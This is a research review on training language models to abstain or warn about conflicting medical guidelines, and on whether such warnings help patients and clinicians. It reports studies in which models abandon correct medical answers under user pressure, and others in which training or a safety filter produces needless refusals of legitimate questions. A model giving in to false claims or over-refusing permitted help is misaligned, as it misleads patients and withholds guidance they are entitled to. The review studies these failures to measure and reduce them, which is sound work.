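SFT raised the share of unanswerable questions that the larger model caught from 13% to 69%, but it also led to many more needless abstentions. After RL, the smaller model abstained correctly on the easier date questions more often than it did after SFT alone, but it almost stopped abstaining on SQuAD. A developer who tested only the training subject would have judged RL a success.

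The mix of training questions probably contributed. Only 12.4% of the easier date questions had no answer, and when Zhou and colleagues raised that share to half, the model abstained on everything. The mix in a conflict dataset could likewise push a model to flag everything or nothing.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) got better results in *Abstain-R1* with a reward similar to what a developer would want for warnings. The model received 0.3 for saying that it couldn't answer an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It lost 1 for refusing a question that had an answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first with SFT and then with RL, and tested it on three sets of unanswerable questions.

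| Test | Abstained before training | Abstained after training | Share of earlier failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, mostly from the same sources as the training data | 9% | 68% | 65% |
| Abstain-QA, not used in training | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| SelfAware, not used in training | 82% | 91% | 51% |

The gain was smaller on new tests, by an amount that varied between them. On SelfAware, the model could improve only a little because the original model already abstained on most of the questions. Needless refusals rose by less than 2 percentage points on the two tests that measured them. Removing the penalty for refusing increased needless refusals on Abstain-Test from 20% to 36%.

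For warnings, the explanation matters more than the decision to abstain. On Abstain-Test, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and correctly said what was missing rose from 1% to 55%. Liang and colleagues couldn't measure this on the other two tests because those tests have no reference explanations. The decision to abstain therefore carried over to some extent, but nobody knows whether the ability to explain it did.

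*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. It reports training a model to abstain on mathematics and testing it on AbstentionBench, which includes medical questions. The model's average F1 score was between 0.47 and 0.68, depending on a training setting, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary model of similar size. The paper calls this "hints of generalization", and that cautious wording is fair because the average doesn't show how the model did on the medical questions.

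*You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads a language model's internal numbers and decides when to abstain. Trained on one dataset, it abstained needlessly on 27% of the answerable questions in a dataset it had never seen. When half of the training examples came from a second dataset, the rate fell to 10%, with no increase in the total number of examples. This is a reason to include several kinds of conflict in a conflict dataset of fixed size, instead of hundreds of examples of one kind.

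### What can undo the behaviour

A model may give a good warning and then drop it when the user objects. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured how often models abandon correct medical answers under pressure. They paired 500 health questions with plausible false claims, which a physician checked, and ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. The supposed user was a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and cited no source, one invented article or invented guidelines. The false claim came either with the original question or as an objection after the model had answered correctly.

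| How the user supported the false claim | Model gave in, claim in the first message | Model gave in, claim made as an objection |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Invented citations made the models more likely to give in at the start but less likely to do so later. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning on whether to believe the user when the citation came as an objection. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, giving in to 8% of objections without a source and 13% of those that cited one invented article.

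Claims of authority also affected how often the models gave in after an objection, which was 9% of the time for physicians and 5% for laypeople. Putting the correct answer in the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so retrieving the right document would not fully prevent a model from withdrawing a warning when a user objects.

The differences between models were larger. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to fewer than 1% of objections, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave in to 14%. So even models that anyone can download can have low rates. Ping and colleagues didn't test proprietary models.

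Each question in the study had one correct answer, so the study doesn't show how the model responds when a user objects to its description of a real dispute. That case is harder to score because the objection may be reasonable. For example, the model should change its advice if a midwife replies that her ward still uses the older labour chart, but keep the warning if she says only that 4 cm is correct and that it should stop confusing her. A test of warnings needs both kinds of objection, because a test with only the second kind would give a good score to a model that never changes its answer.

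Further training can also undo earlier training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites previous findings that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain. Medical models can also be much worse than general ones at a related ability, refusing dangerous medical requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 of these requests, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose, and used a language model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered unsafely 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2% for three medical models from the same family.

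Li and colleagues compared released models whose developers had used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But one of the three came close to the general model, which shows that medical training needn't destroy safe behaviour. Refusing a dangerous request is a different skill from describing a dispute. Developers should repeat the warning test after every later round of training, even one unrelated to conflicts.

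An outside filter would not be an easy fix. When Li and colleagues put the Llama Guard filter in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe, useful guidance fell from 96 to 1 out of 100 because the filter blocked requests without offering any guidance. A filter that added the same caution to every disputed question would have a similar weakness.

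### A test that would settle the question

Existing techniques can test whether warnings carry over. The design proposed below combines parts of the studies above.

A team would first sort real conflicts into kinds. Six reasonable kinds are outdated advice, national differences, committees that weigh the same evidence differently, trials with opposite results, two diseases in one patient, and different medical theories. The team would then train six models, each on a different five kinds, and test each on the kind left out of its training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes a similar separation for abstention, in which no family of questions appears in both training and testing.

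Two more models would make the results interpretable. The first would be trained on the same number of medical records, in the same format, but without conflicts. If it warned users as often as the models trained on conflicts, the conflict data would have contributed nothing. The second would be trained on all six kinds of conflict, but not on the specific conflicts used in the test. If it did much better than a model trained without one kind, the missing kind would explain the gap.

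Every conflict question would need a matched question without a conflict, such as one about the same woman at 7 cm instead of 4 cm. The team should also compare models at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a model could appear to detect more conflicts merely because it warns more readily about everything. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues similarly that a fair comparison of abstention has to hold the share of answered questions fixed.

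A missed warning can also mean that the model has never learned about one of the guidelines. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using drug names that the models already knew. For warnings, the team could ask each question once with both documents in the prompt and once without. If the model failed only without the documents, that would suggest a gap in its stored knowledge.

Clinicians would grade the answers on the four points set out earlier, without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians who label the conflicts should not grade the answers, because they might read their own explanation into a vague warning.

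The number of questions depends on how precise the result must be. To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d²*

questions. For a rate of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 for each kind of conflict. With only 20 questions, the margin would be about 18 points. False alarms need a tighter margin. Estimating a 10% false-alarm rate to within 2 points takes about 865 questions, although the team could pool these across kinds.

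The formula assumes that the 246 questions are independent, but questions about six patients with the same guideline conflict are not. If *m* questions share each conflict and the results within a conflict have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of questions is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With 41 conflicts, six patients each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only about 70, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to more than 9. The team should therefore look for 246 different conflicts of each kind. That seems feasible for conflicts that arise when one patient has two diseases, since Xie and Du found thousands of candidate pairs in 12 guidelines, but it may not be for some other kinds.

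Grading would be the main expense. Six kinds of conflict, each with 246 conflicts and 246 matched questions, make 2,952 questions. Having three models answer each question and two clinicians grade every answer would require 17,712 grades, or about 590 hours at two minutes per grade. A language model could do some of the grading, but only after clinicians had checked its grades on the hardest conflicts, where automated judges have disagreed most.

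Nobody can write a test in advance for a conflict that arises after training, so the team would freeze the model, wait for a guideline to change and then ask about it. For example, a model trained in 2025 could not have learned about the American College of Physicians' 2026 advice on mammograms. Without the new document, it could at most say how recent its information is and that the advice may have changed. AbstentionBench includes general questions whose answers changed after the models' training ended, and more accurate models tended to abstain less on these. With the new document in the prompt, the model should be able to compare the two positions and warn the user. Testing this would show whether it had learned a method for handling conflicts or a list of old disputes.

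## Do warnings help the people who read them?

A model could pass every test described so far without helping its readers. Trials with patients have mostly studied other kinds of caution, such as notices that AI makes mistakes and displays of the model's confidence. These changed how much people trusted or checked an answer, but seeing a model's uncertainty did not help people answer more medical questions correctly. Clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction alerts in their prescribing software, although they act on some kinds of alert far more often than others. None of these studies showed people an answer that pointed out a disagreement between medical sources, so they provide only indirect evidence about conflict warnings.

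### Showing patients that the model is unsure

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American adults eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. The participants all had degrees and none worked in medicine. A quarter saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning or about each word. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

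| Uncertainty shown for | Participants' accuracy | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 67% | 4.3 |
| The whole answer | 62% | 66% | 4.1 |
| Each step | 65% | 67% | 4.0 |
| Each word | 65% | 73% | 4.2 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Marking the doubtful words made people agree with the model more often. Showing doubt at each step led people to check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The display may have looked so thorough that people saw no need to check, and a detailed conflict warning could have the same effect. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that models' frequent overconfidence in their answers and the difficulty of the questions may explain why accuracy did not improve. With 48 people in each group, the trial could also have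 missed a small benefit.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) similarly reports that when an AI's explanation was inconsistent, participants became less confident in their own answers, but their accuracy didn't reliably change.

A larger trial, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings about AI in general. It showed 116 American adults the usual one-line disclaimer and 384 others a series of cards on specific risks, with examples. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations about health. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks did.

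The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance). The trial also did not measure whether people decided well, and lower trust is an improvement only for someone who trusted the chatbot too much. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, people who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking felt less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that warnings may be least helpful to readers who find it hardest to weigh evidence.

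### From a list of possibilities to a decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whole conversations with language models. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

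The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people using the models. People using the models chose the right level of care at most 44% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

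Some participants left out important symptoms, but the models' responses included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Many participants therefore received the right answer and didn't use it. The models' responses contained 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct, while participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct. Participants were thus only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. This is strong evidence against hedging, which also leaves the reader to choose from a list. The models are old, and responses from newer ones may include better questions.

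The order of an answer matters too. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on when to seek care, describes a reply to a dizzy user that contains relevant medical information but asks for a missing detail only at the very end, even though supplying that detail is the one thing the user needs to do next. By that standard, the mammogram warning in the first section gives its advice too late, because it describes several organisations' positions before telling the woman what she could do. A better opening would be "At 42 you can start mammograms now or wait, and both are reasonable."

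### Does disagreement put people off medical advice?

People who get conflicting health advice often report confusion and distrust. In *Why would I need more?* (2026), older adults in UK focus groups on dietary protein said changing guidelines had made them distrust researchers and official bodies. One 75-year-old woman recalled hearing that a food was good for her, "And then a year later, this is going to kill you." *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) also argues that conflicting messages from credible sources can reduce trust, as with vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

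A model that warned about every dispute could make readers more distrustful. But much of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which can't show whether conflict causes distrust or distrustful people notice more conflict. A single explanation of why two committees disagree also differs from two contradictory headlines. The explanation might reduce confusion, or the reader might remember only that experts disagree.

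Most people would still come across conflicting advice if a model didn't mention it. *Conflicting health information*, a 2016 review, found that roughly 50% to 75% of patients in the studies it covers saw conflicts in the advice on cancer screening. If a woman has heard two starting ages for mammograms and a chatbot gives her one of them without explanation, she still doesn't know why some sources recommend the other.

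### The decline of disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often models state that they aren't medical professionals or can't replace one. They asked 17 language models 500 common patient questions, three times each.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
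| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicines. For medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the paper's own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin pictures. The average across all four 2025 models is about 10%.

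The count also depends on how disclaimers are defined. Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) included it, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models advised consulting a professional. The models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. In a later test on back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), 83% of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. So disclaimers have not disappeared, although some kinds are now rare.

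It is unclear whether warnings help readers. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers barely affected how people saw AI-generated content and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. Disclaimers also seem to be a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) judged 38% of DeepSeek R1's answers on eye emergencies potentially harmful. Cases that received more disclaimers were hardly more likely to receive harmful answers.

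If developers brought back generic disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor", readers who saw them on every answer still couldn't tell which answers involved conflicting guidelines. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to vary with the seriousness of the case. Readers would then know when a mistake could cause serious harm, but not what the sources disagree about.

### Why clinicians override alerts

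Prescribing software already warns clinicians about risks such as drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules, which cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept the system.

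False alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies in drug databases as other causes of the problem. Database inconsistencies can themselves be conflicts between sources, which the software passes on to clinicians as unreliable alerts.

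Clinicians sometimes override an alert for sensible reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease that clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

The next table shows how much the response to alerts can vary. The first three rows come from *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), which describes a hospital that sorts prescription alerts by seriousness. The last two come from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers.

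| Alert | Number of alerts | Share that stopped or changed a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory level | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning level | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder level | 52,146 | 1% |
| Genetic alert, patient new to these painkillers | 949 | 96% |
| Genetic alert, patient had taken them before | 1,412 | 40% |

A mandatory alert is presumably hard to bypass, so the 97% figure doesn't show that clinicians found it convincing. The genetic alerts are more informative. Clinicians usually accepted them for a new drug but not for one the patient had already taken, perhaps because the patient seemed to tolerate it. This suggests that clinicians weigh an alert against what they already know about the patient.

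Some of this should apply to warnings written by a language model. Clinicians would probably learn to skip the warnings if false alarms were frequent, and a reminder irrelevant to the decision would have little effect. A developer could keep the most prominent position for conflicts that change the treatment and move the rest to a note. The warning thresholds calculated earlier, which depend on the harm of a missed conflict, are one way to decide which conflicts go where.

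Other lessons from drug alerts may not apply to conflict warnings. An alert interrupts a clinician who didn't ask for it, whereas a conflict warning is part of an answer the clinician requested, so it may annoy less. The warning can also take account of the patient's history, which many alerts don't. But a drug alert follows a fixed rule that a pharmacist can inspect, while a model can invent a guideline or misstate its date. Prescribing software also records each time a clinician overrides an alert, but nobody can tell whether a clinician skipped the warning in a model's answer. To find out whether model-written warnings work, a hospital would have to compare treatment decisions made with and without them.

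### When the harm is in what an answer leaves out

Omissions can be as dangerous as bad advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real consultations in which a generalist physician had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as harm by commission.

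In the latest version of the study, from 2026, following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than inaction. *IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance between omission and commission in all six models it tested.

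NOHARM supports more complete advice but provides little evidence about conflict warnings in particular. Failing to mention a dispute is also an omission. NOHARM notes that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, and the same is true of an answer that follows one guideline and ignores another. But the test scores actions, so a model would gain nothing by explaining that guidelines differ. Actions rated from 4 to 6, where the balance of benefit and harm was uncertain, carry no harm score. The specialists also had to approve each case and its recommendations, which probably removed many disputed cases.

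The harm figures may also be too high. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions were also counselling or follow-up steps, which a physician might add without help.

The same team's trial with 101 American physicians shows that complete advice isn't enough. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Plans that included all of its suggestions would have scored higher than the physicians' actual plans or the model's own. Physicians may pass over warnings about conflicting sources in the same way. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes two earlier trials that also found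 modest gains. In one, with 50 physicians, GPT-4 raised diagnostic scores by 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In the other, with 92, it raised scores for treatment plans by 6.5 points but added two minutes per case.

### A burden or a choice?

Critics can argue that warnings shift work onto the reader. A developer has time and can hire clinicians to weigh the evidence, while a patient may be ill, frightened and unable to judge a clinical trial. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues couldn't reliably choose the right condition from two or three. A company could also use a warning to avoid blame, by saying afterwards that it told the user about the risk.

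But a patient can't choose an option she has never heard of, and the choice a model makes for her may not reflect a careful judgement. For instance, the models that Bazerbachi and colleagues tested usually followed American guidelines when nobody named a country.

The argument for disclosing a conflict is strongest when the decision depends on the patient's values, as it does with mammograms for women in their forties. It is weak when one source is out of date or when both sources lead to the same action. In an emergency, the patient needs an instruction first and can hear about any disagreement later. Much of the burden on readers also comes from poorly written warnings. A model can begin with a reasonable default, explain the dispute in a few sentences and state which preference would favor the other choice. A woman deciding about mammograms still has to judge for herself how much she minds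 a false-positive result.

A trial could test whether warnings help by randomly giving people a confident answer, a hedged answer or a conflict warning. Because no single choice about mammograms at 42 is right for everyone, the researchers could ask women beforehand how they feel about false-positive results and missed cancers, then check whether their choices fit. They should also include questions with one right answer, and questions about urgent symptoms to see whether warnings make people delay care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in choices that fit people's preferences, the trial would need about 385 people per group, or 1,155 in all, which is fewer than Bean and colleagues recruited. The participants would have to be real people, because when Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients did better than the human ones.
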